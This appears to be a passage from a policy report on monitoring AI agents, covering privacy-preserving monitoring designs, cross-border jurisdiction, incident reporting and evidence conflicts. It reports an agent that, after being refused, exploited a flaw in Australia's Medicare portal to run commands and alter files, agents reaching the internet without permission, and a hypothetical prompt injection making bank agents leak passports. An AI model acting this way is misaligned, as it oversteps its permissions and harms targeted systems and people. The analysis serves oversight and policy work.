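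According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a business customer that serves many people can attach a safety identifier to its traffic so that OpenAI can act against one person instead of the customer's whole account. If the identifier is a code, only the customer needs to know whom it represents.

The Google searches show how codes can fail. In *Chatrie*, Google first gave the police data without names on 19 people near the bank. The police then chose nine of them for closer study and received three names. But the second-stage data, still without names, showed trips to private homes, a school and a hospital, which might be enough to identify someone. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson notes that the police had asked for further data on all 19 and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Because codes protect people only as well as the keyholder does, the bank's keyholder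 should be able to refuse a manager's request and should record every name it reveals.

#### Summaries of grouped activity

Anthropic introduced an influential version of this method in 2024 with Clio, a system for studying how people use its chatbot. A model records the topic and other features of each conversation, and software groups similar conversations. A model then describes each group, with instructions to leave out private details. Clio drops groups that come from too few accounts and checks the rest for remaining private information. Analysts can study broad patterns without reading individual conversations. In one case, Clio revealed a network of accounts producing spam to influence search engines, a pattern that would have been difficult to see in any one conversation.

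Anthropic has since used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on the kinds of work people do with its models. OpenAI also groups similar conversations, and its system card describes using these groups to help select difficult cases for cybersecurity tests, with identifying details removed. A test case based on one conversation may reveal more about a person than a description of thousands of conversations.

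A minimum group size protects privacy but also hides rare misconduct. If the bank described only groups of at least 100 actions, the five harmful actions among its 500,000 would never appear on their own, but an unfair pattern across 400 Singaporean applications could. Summaries therefore work better for comparing groups than for catching one stolen passport. They can still expose private information if a description repeats a private detail, or if an attacker opens many accounts and fills them with text similar to the target's so that a tiny group passes the minimum. The method also protects people only from analysts, because the company's software still uses a model to read every original conversation.

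#### Monitors that report only flags

A monitor can read everything but show people only the cases it flags. OpenAI's two-level cybersecurity monitor uses a fast classifier to recognise the topic and a reasoning model to judge how dangerous the answer is. If a customer has arranged for OpenAI to keep none of its data, OpenAI automatically blocks high-risk content unless the customer belongs to its trusted-access programme. OpenAI manually reviews suspicious accounts only where it does keep data, and only in certain cases.

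A company that keeps no traces loses much of its ability to detect problems. Nobody can check whether a flag was right, look for patterns that develop slowly, or search old traces after discovering a new attack. A company that keeps only the flagged traces can check its false alarms, but it can't investigate what the monitor missed.

Flags also expose innocent people. The hypothetical bank's 100 or so false alarms a day add up to more than 36,000 a year. If the monitor misreads documents from one country more often, customers who use those documents will have their files opened more often too. Someone can also change what the monitor looks for without any change visible to customers, so a search for stolen passports could become a search for political donations.

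*Search and Seizure Budgets* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2023) proposes a cap on how many searches and seizures the police may conduct in a given period. A company could adapt this idea by letting reviewers open at most 150 traces a day. The cap would partly replace the limit that expense once placed on surveillance, because reviewers would have to choose the most serious cases. But it could also leave an attack undetected on a day with 1,000 genuine alerts, so the company would need an emergency exception that expires quickly and leaves a record.

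#### Computation in sealed hardware

Some processors can run a program in encrypted memory that even the machine's owner can't normally read. Before sending any data, the bank can ask for cryptographic proof of which program is running. An outside vendor's monitor could then read a full trace, including the passport, and release only its verdict. Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses a related design to run AI models on Apple's servers without giving its staff access to users' requests.

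In principle this doesn't reduce detection, since the monitor has access to everything. But the vendor's engineers can't examine missed cases, so they have to improve the monitor with invented examples or cases that the bank releases. The bank must also inspect each new version, because the proof shows which program is running but not whether it is well designed. For example, a monitor that releases long explanations could reveal the passport number in one of them.

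The hardware can also fail. In October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from protected systems built on Intel and AMD processors. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, so the main risk comes from whoever runs the data centre, one of the parties that sealed hardware is supposed to keep out.

The measures work better together. The bank could put a monitor in sealed hardware, give it coded traces and let it send reviewers only flags. Group summaries could help catch slow patterns. But none of these measures protects an officer from her employer if the employer holds both the original traces and the key.

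### New uses for old records

Google collected Location History to improve its apps and let people look up where they had been. In 2016 it received its first warrant for data on every phone near a crime scene. It received 982 such warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The records existed and were easy to search, so the police found a use for them that most users didn't know about.

People could find new uses for agents' traces in the same way. The bank's managers might want to rank officers by speed, its marketing department to know which customers are short of money, and the police to get the names of everyone who sent money to a particular charity. Foreign authorities can demand the traces too. Each request might seem reasonable by itself, and models are cheap enough to make all of them affordable.

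Some new uses of recorded conversations benefit the public. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took conversations from an earlier model, removed identifying details and had the new model write its own version of the last reply. This gave a more realistic estimate than invented questions could of how often the model would break the rules. It makes sense to judge each use separately, and to treat uses that affect an identifiable person much more strictly than tests of a model.

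The surest protection is to hold no central record. In July 2025 Google moved Location History onto users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer warrants for the data of everyone in an area. A provider of personal assistants could also keep traces on users' devices, but then it could no longer compare them to notice coordination like that in the Hugging Face incident.

Central records also give power to whoever holds them. Chan and colleagues warn that companies providing access to agents would hold substantial power, and point out that one company could operate in several fields with different regulators, such as finance and law. Since almost all leading agents use one of three families of models, a few hosts could in principle learn about someone's bank, employer and doctor from separate customers' calls. A host could also study how its business customers work and then compete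 with them. Contracts that forbid a host from keeping or reusing calls reduce this risk, but outsiders have difficulty checking that the host complies, though sealed hardware makes this easier.

### The harm unwatched agents can do

Monitoring often exposes the same people a misbehaving agent would harm, such as the ChatGPT users whose images OpenAI's agents leaked. Stored records can also reveal such harm. If OpenAI had deleted its old records to protect privacy, the Australian authorities might never have learned that an agent had been inside their Medicare portal.

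For each passport theft or similar harm that the invented bank stops, a reviewer looks at about 25 files needlessly. Most customers would probably accept that, because bank staff would have read their files anyway and a thief could do far more damage with a passport than a reviewer who must keep it confidential. If harmful actions were ten times rarer, reviewers would open about 250 files needlessly for each one they caught, and the case for reviewing them would be weaker.

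For the bank's employees, the balance depends on how the bank uses the results. The bank can catch a hijacked agent without knowing which officer assigned the case, so it can keep officers' names coded until a serious flag makes one relevant. Ranking officers by their traces would do little to protect customers and could make them less safe, because an officer who knows the bank times her approvals has a reason to approve faster.

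Personal assistants are the hardest case. Nobody used to read all of someone's letters, searches and appointments, so monitoring an assistant that handles them takes away privacy that people had. But an assistant with access to a mailbox and a bank account can also do its owner serious harm. A monitor on the owner's device, or in sealed hardware, could block dangerous actions and alert the owner before anyone else. It would miss some attacks that are visible only across thousands of users, though the provider could detect some of these by asking users to share the traces of blocked actions. Such a monitor seems better than a permanent central record of everyone's affairs, at least for assistants that can't do much damage to anyone except their owner.

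## Whose law applies when an agent acts in several countries?

The rules on monitoring staff differ between Frankfurt and New York, but each office stays in one place. One of the invented bank's agents can look up a company in Singapore, call a model in the United States and write to a director in London, all within a minute. Several countries' laws usually apply to the agent at once, and the country with the best reason to object may have no practical way to punish anyone.

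### Three powers and four grounds

Jurisdiction includes the powers to make rules, judge conduct and enforce the result. International law gives states much more freedom to make rules about conduct abroad than to enforce them there. In the *Lotus* case (1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not use its power on another state's territory without permission, but has wide freedom to apply its laws to events abroad. Singapore may therefore forbid a German bank from breaking into Singaporean computers, but its police can't search the bank's offices in Frankfurt without Germany's permission.

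A state needs a reason to apply its law. The simplest is territory, meaning that the conduct happened inside its borders. Under the effects principle, a state can also govern conduct abroad that causes substantial harm at home. Under the nationality principle, it can regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. Under the protective principle, it can govern foreign acts against the state itself, such as forging its passports.

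These grounds overlap, and international law doesn't rank them. *Solving the Internet Jurisdiction Puzzle* (Svantesson, 2017) proposes a different test for online conduct. Under this test, a state should act only if it has a substantial connection to the matter and a legitimate interest in it, and if acting is reasonable given everyone else's interests. This is vaguer than asking where something happened, but it suits agents because their physical location often matters very little.

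### The places one action can touch

Suppose an officer in Frankfurt asks one of the bank's agents to check a company in Singapore. The agent's software runs on rented machines in Ireland and calls the American model. Singapore's company register blocks access to one page, so the agent finds a flaw in the website and uses it to copy the page. The page contains a director's home address in London.

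| Place | In the invented case | Law it may point to | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The officer in Frankfurt | German employment and criminal law | Territory |
| Deployer | The German bank | The AI Act and the GDPR | Territory, nationality |
| Developer | The American model company | US federal law and the law of its home state | Territory, nationality |
| Server | Rented machines in Ireland | Irish computer-crime law | Territory |
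| Target system | The register in Singapore | Singapore's Computer Misuse Act | Territory, effects, protection of the state |
| Person harmed | The director in London | British law on privacy and damages | Effects |

The answer also depends on the legal question. A prosecutor would probably start with the target system's location, since Singapore's computer-crime law covers computers in Singapore even when the offender is elsewhere. If the director sued the bank for damages, the court would usually look at where the harm occurred. The server's location is the weakest basis for choosing a law, because a cloud company can move the work to another country overnight without telling the bank.

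The bank will need to know these places if something goes wrong, and an ordinary trace may not include them. A record of a tool call shows the web address but not necessarily the country where the server is. Adding each server's region and each client's location would take almost no extra work.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal. The Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the break-in as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. There were fewer laws that could apply than in the bank's case, because OpenAI was the user, deployer and developer, and the target and anyone harmed were in Australia.

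Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. It reports that the agent, which was researching public spending on medicine, was an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where researchers look up totals. This was between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, so Australian documents give that date rather than 18 June.

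The portal also refused some of the agent's requests. The agent then found that it could make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records or kept access. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the agent had chosen to "scale the fence" but called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

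Nobody in Australia noticed the case until OpenAI reported it. OpenAI found it while searching its old records after the attack on Hugging Face, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, the company emailed the address for public security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

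In Australian time, 83 days passed between the break-in and the email. OpenAI took about 54 days to discover what its agent had done and another 29 to tell the victim. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that Australia may require AI companies to report breaches under a rule modelled on its existing 72-hour rule for firms that suffer an intrusion. If the 72 hours ran from discovery, the rule would have brought the notice forward by 26 days. A reporting deadline alone would not have shortened the 54 or so days before discovery, which depended on how well OpenAI monitored its agents.

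#### The hearing and the other sites

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic attended an Australian Senate hearing on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and apologised. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

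Kwon said OpenAI's staff had written to technical staff because they treated the breach as a technical matter. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes his promise that the company will now notify victims "even if we don't fully understand the situation". He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting because it would set clear expectations. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government website.

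When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in September, he said the agents might also have interacted with the websites of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a crime-statistics bureau in New South Wales and the Victorian health department. Marles said these contacts appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. That now looks too favourable in the Institute's case, because the agent reportedly tried to get non-public data there.

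OpenAI was quicker to report that its agents had taken bushfire data from a New South Wales government website in June. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026) relays Guardian reporting that the company discovered the case on 29 September and informed the state and the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, after a 48-hour review. The delay between discovery and notice fell from 29 days to about two without any change in the law, so public criticism had some effect. But by the time OpenAI gave notice, more than three months had passed since the agents took the data.

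#### The legal result so far

In September Albanese said there would "obviously be legal consequences", but OpenAI has faced none. In November the Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime, had not begun an investigation and saw no need for further action at that stage, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. No court has therefore considered whether OpenAI broke Australian law.

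On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations from a review of the incident and accepted all of them, but it kept the review secret. One recommendation is that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour, within a set time. Another is to protect companies that report promptly, with something like Australia's "limited use" rule, which restricts how the authorities may use what a company tells them about a cyberattack. The recommendations create no reporting duty and set no starting date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

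The government also plans a new AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties, and it expects to introduce a bill in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists the obligations the government is considering for AI companies, including security controls during development and deployment, rapid notice of incidents, and independent evaluation of models. Covering development matters because a law limited to released systems would have missed the Medicare agent, which was never a product.

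### What could Australia enforce?

Australia has a strong claim to apply its own law, because the agent entered an Australian government system and had its effects there. The computer offences in Australia's Criminal Code cover conduct abroad if the result occurs in Australia, so an Australian court could probably hear a case against an American company.

Collecting a penalty would be harder. Australia could take money or property that OpenAI holds in the country. To collect anything else, it would need help from an American court, and American courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' fines. No country can extradite a company. Extraditing an executive would normally require evidence against that person and conduct that is a crime in both countries. A parliamentary committee has even less power, because it cannot force someone in California to attend a hearing.

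Australia has some practical power over OpenAI because the company wants to do business there. TimesLIVE reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had partnerships with planned data centres, among the country's largest, that were waiting for government clearance. A company that expects to earn money in Australia for years has good reason to pay a fine that no American court would enforce. Australia would have little such power over a small developer with no Australian customers. Using this power also carries a political risk, since the US government has already objected to Australia's rules for social media companies.

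Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales' AI Institute, doubts that fines work because he says it's almost impossible to fine such wealthy companies enough. He wants the people in charge to be criminally liable. Basing fines on revenue would partly address his objection. Under the AI Act, fines can reach 7 percent of worldwide turnover for banned uses of AI and 3 percent for most other breaches, which would be significant even for a very large company.

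### Crimes that require intent

The most relevant Australian offence is unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data. The agent probably did both, because adding a file counts as modification. But the offence also requires a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, calls AI agents "a poor fit" for it. An agent is not a legal person, so it can't legally have intent. A prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company that deployed it had that intent and knowledge, which is very difficult if nobody directed or foresaw its actions.

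Australian law offers one way around this. A company can be guilty if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, even if no executive ordered it. A prosecutor might use an argument from Dana McKay, an associate dean at RMIT University, who says it is "a bit disingenuous" to call the agent misaligned, because developers build these models to overcome obstacles. In late May, three weeks before the Medicare case, OpenAI staff had also seen agents reach the internet without permission.

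This argument has gaps. A company can build a model that persists at its task without tolerating break-ins, and the warnings in May concerned agents in other tests. The corporate rules also apply only if an employee, officer or agent of the company carried out the physical act, and a court might well decide that "agent" here means a person.

The recommended "failure to prevent" offence would avoid most of these problems. A company would commit it if a model it was responsible for developing engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove what anyone at the company intended, and the trial would mainly concern the company's precautions. Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials.

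Courts would then have to decide what counts as reasonable. Walsh suggests disconnecting the computer from the internet, but that would have made the Medicare agent's research impossible. In The Indian Express, Chetan Arora of Monash University proposes a narrower test, under which a monitor should treat it as a warning sign when an agent is refused access and then tries another way. This test takes little compute and would probably have flagged the Medicare agent, though it would also flag many agents that respond to a refusal by finding a permitted source.

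The choice of offence affects a company's incentive to monitor its agents. If guilt depends on knowledge, a company that watches its agents closely collects evidence against itself, while one that doesn't look can say it never knew. Ignorance is a weaker defence when guilt depends on whether the company took reasonable steps, and good monitoring then helps the company. The proposed offence covers the company that develops the model, so it would not obviously apply to the invented bank, which bought its model from someone else.

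### How far European law reaches

Under Article 2, the EU AI Act applies to providers that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, and to deployers established or located in the EU. It also applies to providers and deployers elsewhere if their system's output is used in the EU. Gerrish Legal's *Artificial Intelligence 2026 Comparisons* (2026) adds that some American state laws may apply to the same system at the same time, for example because its provider has its headquarters in the state concerned.

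Under Article 3, the GDPR covers the use of personal data in the activities of an establishment in the EU, no matter where the computers are or where the people concerned live. It also applies to companies with no EU office if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

| Who runs the agent | AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| The bank in Frankfurt, for a client in Singapore | Applies, because the deployer is in the EU | Applies, because the work belongs to an EU establishment |
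| A separate subsidiary in Singapore, for local clients only | Probably doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply |
| The same subsidiary, which sends credit scores to Frankfurt for a decision | Applies, because the output is used in the EU | Applies to the bank's use of the scores |
| An American lender with no EU office, for borrowers in Germany | Applies, because the output is used in the EU | Applies, because it offers a service to people in the EU |

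Even where the AI Act applies, the duties to log and monitor depend on whether the use is high-risk. In the first row, a Singaporean applicant has the same right to see her data under the GDPR as the woman in Germany whose overdraft the bank refused. The result in the second row depends on the subsidiary being a separate company. A branch is legally part of the bank, so the bank could not avoid the Act by moving the agents to a Singapore branch.

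The phrase "output used in the Union" fits a credit score better than an action. If an American agent breaks into a German server, it's not clear that anybody in Germany has "used" its output. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system's release, except for tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI says the Australian breaches occurred while it was evaluating an unreleased model. If the agent had entered a German portal instead, OpenAI could have argued that the exemption covered it, and a regulator could have replied that running an agent on live websites was a test in real-world conditions. German computer-crime law would apply either way, but it would raise the same difficulty over intent.

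### Duties outside the European Union

Other countries have fewer rules written for AI, and the duties most likely to affect a company that runs agents come from privacy, cybersecurity and banking law. In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act apply to large developers of the most powerful models. Illinois has amended its Human Rights Act to cover employers' use of AI. Britain has no general AI law, so companies there follow the UK GDPR and the rules for their industry. China regulates anyone who runs a network, and Singapore combines binding data-protection law with voluntary guidance on agents.

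| Place | Who has the duty | Main duty | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Large frontier developers | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Binding since 1 January 2026 |
| New York | Large frontier developers | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Employers | Tell people when AI is used in decisions such as hiring and dismissal | Binding since 1 January 2026 |
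| United Kingdom | Controllers of personal data | Report breaches that put people at risk within 72 hours | Binding since 2018 |
| China: logs | Network operators | Monitor the network and keep its logs for at least six months | Binding since June 2017 |
| China: incidents | Network operators | Report more serious incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure | Binding since 1 November 2025 |
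| Singapore: personal data | Organisations that hold the data | Report serious breaches within three days of assessing them as serious | Binding since February 2021 |
| Singapore: agents | Organisations that deploy agents | Limit agents' access, set points for human approval and monitor agents in use | Voluntary guidance, January 2026 |

Only the last row is specifically about agents, and it is voluntary. California's law would probably not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, because it defines a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Any report would also have gone to an emergency office in California, which has no obvious duty to warn Australia.

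#### The bank's fleet

Few of these rules require the bank to monitor its agents. The Californian and New York laws apply to the American company that hosts the bank's model. The Illinois law applies only if the bank employs people there and uses AI to make decisions about them. Banking rules are more demanding. American regulators require banks, including the US branches of foreign banks, to report serious computer incidents within 36 hours. Singapore's financial regulator requires the banks it licenses to report severe incidents within an hour of discovery.

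Suppose a hidden instruction makes the bank's agents send out clients' passports. The monitor flags the first upload at 10 p.m., but no one reads the alert until 9 a.m. If hundreds of agents have followed the instruction by then, the incident could be serious enough to report in every country where the bank has clients.

| Deadline, if it runs from the alert | Time left at 9 a.m. |
|---|---|
| Singapore, banking: 1 hour | Missed by 10 hours |
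| China, network operators: 4 hours | Missed by 7 hours |
| United States, banking: 36 hours | 25 hours |
| EU, personal data: 72 hours | 61 hours |

The bank might argue that it discovered the incident only when someone read the alert, and under some of these rules it might be right. The American deadline, for example, runs from when the bank determines that a reportable incident has occurred. But a regulator may not accept that a bank can delay discovery by leaving its alerts unread. The safest course is to have someone on duty at night for the most serious alerts, with authority to notify each regulator. This would cost more than the two reviewers the bank might otherwise need, but far less than reviewing every flagged case at night.

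The bank can meet most of these duties by following the strictest one, because a report filed early for one country will rarely miss another country's deadline. It could use the shortest deadline and the longest retention period for the whole fleet. This is simple, but it means sending some regulators reports about incidents that later turn out to be harmless.

### Contracts made by agents

Agents also make agreements across borders. Suppose the bank's agent negotiates account fees with a Singapore company's agent. The bank's agent misreads a price list and accepts a monthly fee of $50 instead of $500. The bank wants to cancel the contract, but the company wants to keep the price.

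UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model laws for trade, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under the model law, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it. The parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they don't, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system to perform them. The bank would therefore be responsible for its agent's acceptance.

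Under a further provision on unexpected actions, the company couldn't rely on the $50 fee if the bank could not reasonably have expected its agent to accept it and the company knew, or should have known, that the bank didn't expect it. A fee of a tenth of the published price might meet this test, while a 10 percent discount almost certainly would not. When both sides use agents, it's harder to say what the company should have known, since perhaps no person there saw the offer. The trace of the company's agent might show whether the agent had detected the mistake.

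The model law has no rule for choosing which country's law governs a contract. In EU courts, the Rome I Regulation lets the parties choose. If they don't, a contract for services normally follows the law of the country where the service provider is habitually resident. For the bank that would be Germany, or Singapore if its Singapore branch provides the account. A Singaporean court would use its own rules and might reach a different answer.

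Rühl (2021), in *Smart (Legal) Contracts, or: Which (Contract) Law for Smart Contracts?*, argues that Rome I can already be used to determine the governing law for contracts that software carries out. This seems right when two identified companies use agents, because the rules depend on the companies, not the software. Rome I is less helpful when the other party is unidentified, which is one reason for agents to carry identifiers. The server's location is a poor substitute, since the UN's 2005 convention on electronic contracts, to which Singapore is a party, provides that equipment alone does not make a place of business.

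Another proposal, in Chopra and White's *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), would make the question harder by treating software somewhat like a human agent who acts for a principal. The bank could then argue that its agent had exceeded its authority. But Rome I excludes the question of whether an agent can bind a principal, so each EU country would use its own rules to choose the law on that point. Those rules often refer to where the agent does business, and software has no place of business. According to Gerrish Legal, agents are not legal persons under current EU law, and responsibility generally rests with the organisation that deploys them. Treating the agent as the bank's tool is more practical for now because it keeps the whole dispute under one law.

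The bank can avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing on a governing law before the agents start to negotiate, and by blocking its agent from going below a set fee. A clause choosing German law would settle the dispute over the $50 fee, but it would not bind Singapore's police or data-protection regulator if the agent also broke into the company register.

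## What happens when two countries make opposite demands on the same records?

The hypothetical bank can choose which country's law governs its contracts, but it can't choose which governments may demand its records or forbid it to hand them over. If one government's demand conflicts with another's prohibition, the bank may have to break one law to obey the other.

### Keep everything, or delete it

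European lawmakers wrote the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs to fit with the GDPR's storage limits. Nobody has coordinated American court orders with European privacy law in this way.

In late 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that might be relevant. The order covered temporary chats and the answers that business customers received through OpenAI's programming interface (API), which OpenAI had previously kept for only 30 days (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*). Wang wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

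The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions and most API customers, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, or API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose data OpenAI never stores. OpenAI lists no exception for Europeans, so whether deleted conversations were kept depended on the customer's contract, not on where the customer lived.

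European law gave OpenAI little support for keeping Europeans' deleted chats. The GDPR lets a company refuse erasure to meet a legal obligation, but only one under EU or member-state law. A separate exception covers data needed for legal claims, and it isn't limited to claims in European courts. That exception could justify keeping chats that reproduced newspaper articles, but it is much harder to apply to everyone's chats about their health or marriage. When OpenAI addressed whether the order violated the GDPR, it said only that it had to follow the law and that the newspaper's demand didn't match its privacy standards.

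The district judge rejected OpenAI's objections, but the company later reached a deal with the newspapers, and Wang approved it on 9 October. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports that, under the deal, the duty to "preserve and segregate all output log data" ended on 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the United Kingdom. This exception for European data came only after 136 days. Other users' deleted chats from April to September 2025 stayed in a locked store, which OpenAI says only a small legal and security team can open.

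A similar order could require the company hosting the invented bank's model to keep data that the bank had scheduled for deletion. If each action produced one call to the model, the host would save up to 68 million calls in 136 days, minus those from the Chinese business. These might include the hospital letter that a German customer sent to explain her missed payments. Even if the bank's contract required early deletion, such contracts usually make an exception for legal duties to keep data. An agreement that the host never stores the calls would have protected the bank in 2025, but it would also remove the second record that investigators can use when the bank's own traces are wrong or missing.

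### Hand it over, or keep it back

Suppose an American prosecutor suspects a German company of fraud and wants the trace of its application to the bank. The prosecutor could seek it from the bank or from the company that hosts the model.

The prosecutor can get the records more easily from the host. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, requires providers of communication and computing services under American jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. If the host kept the bank's calls on a server in Frankfurt, the prosecutor could still demand them. The Act gives providers a formal way to object when a demand conflicts with the law of a country that has a special agreement with the United States, such as Britain or Australia. Talks on an agreement with the EU began in 2019. Without one, the host would have to rely on comity, the respect that courts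 show for other countries' laws.

If the prosecutor approaches the bank directly, Article 48 of the GDPR makes the foreign order to hand over personal data enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) explain that some disclosures are still allowed without one, but the bank needs a legal basis for using the data and, separately, one of the GDPR's grounds for sending them abroad, and the foreign request is neither. If a treaty lets the two governments cooperate, the bank should generally refer the prosecutor to the German authorities.

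The EDPB also says that a business can't collect and store personal data just in case the police want it later. The bank therefore couldn't keep every trace on the grounds that an American prosecutor might ask for one.

Article 48 doesn't apply when a foreign authority approaches a parent company in the authority's own country and the parent asks its European subsidiary for the data, although the subsidiary must still meet the GDPR's other rules on transfers. It also offers little protection for calls that the host already holds in the United States. The EU's standard contract for transfers requires the host to tell the bank about a demand, if the law allows, and to challenge it if there are reasonable grounds.

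China's rules are stricter. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law sets the same rule for personal information. Neither article gives an organisation any other ground for deciding on its own to hand over the data. Because Article 36 covers all data, the bank would still need approval even if it replaced customers' names with codes.

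Since 18 August 2026, EU authorities have also been able to order online service providers to produce evidence for criminal cases wherever they store it, according to Mondaq's *EU E-Evidence* (2026). Providers generally have 10 days to respond, or 8 hours in an emergency. Financial services are exempt, so a prosecutor couldn't use these orders on the bank, but its model host may well be covered. Providers that don't comply risk fines of up to 2 percent of worldwide turnover, though they can raise certain conflicts with other countries' laws, according to Loksa's *E-Evidence Regulation in Force* (2026). An American host could face such a conflict, because US law generally forbids providers from giving the content of communications directly to a foreign government without an agreement.

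### How American courts weigh the conflict

American judges still follow the U.S. Supreme Court's *Société Nat. Ind. Aéro. v. U. S. Dist. Court*, a 1987 decision usually called *Aérospatiale*. After a French-made plane crashed in Iowa, the plaintiffs demanded documents from two companies owned by the French state. The companies relied partly on a French blocking statute, a law that forbids giving evidence to foreign courts outside official channels. They wanted the plaintiffs to first use the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty under which one country's courts ask another's for help.

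The U.S. Supreme Court refused to make the treaty compulsory. It held that an American court can still order a company under its jurisdiction to produce evidence, even if producing it breaks a blocking statute. But it told judges to consider the foreign country's interests, and listed five factors from a draft restatement of American foreign-relations law.

Suppose an American client sues the bank because an agent sent the passports of the client's directors to an attacker. The client believes the bank had seen the same attack in China months earlier and asks for the Chinese traces.

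| Factor | In the invented dispute | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the evidence | The traces could prove that the bank knew about the attack | Client |
| How specific the request is | The client wants only traces that contain one hidden sentence | Client |
| Whether the information originated in the United States | It originated in China | Bank |
| Other ways to get the information | An alert log in Frankfurt may show the same thing | Bank, if the log is detailed enough |
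| Each country's interests | The United States wants a fair trial with full evidence, and China wants control over data stored there | Disputed |

In a partial dissent joined by three colleagues, Justice Harry Blackmun predicted that judges would favour the procedures they knew. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* argues that he was right. It reports that trial courts now never require one party to use the treaty to get evidence from another, and that they repeatedly call the treaty slow and expensive without having tried it. According to JD Supra, Geoffrey Sant's *Court-Ordered Law Breaking* (2015) found that courts decided each of the four subjective factors in favour of American disclosure at least four times as often as against it, and two of them ten times as often.

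These ratios alone don't prove bias, because companies may settle or negotiate requests they would otherwise defeat. The study also came out before the GDPR applied. But Transnational Litigation Blog's *Foreign Data Protection Laws* still calls the test "a dead end" for those resisting disclosure, and notes that the burden falls on whoever relies on the foreign law. The bank will therefore probably lose if it only tells the judge that Chinese law forbids disclosure.

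#### Choosing which law to break

If the American judge orders disclosure and China refuses its approval, the bank can't obey both. Suppose the judge fines it $50,000 a day until it produces the traces. After 14 days it would have paid $700,000, about as much as the maximum fine of 5 million yuan for breaching Article 36. But the personal-information law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of a year's turnover, and Chinese authorities can also punish the employees responsible. The American judge could also tell the jury to assume that the missing traces would have hurt the bank's case. A company in this position will often choose the breach with the lighter consequences, which gives each country a reason to raise its penalties.

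Showing good faith helps a company that can't produce the records a court demands. In 1958 the US Supreme Court ruled that a judge shouldn't have dismissed a Swiss company's case for failing to produce records when Swiss law barred it from doing so and it had tried to comply. The bank should ask for Chinese approval early, document its efforts and offer the Frankfurt alert log as a substitute.

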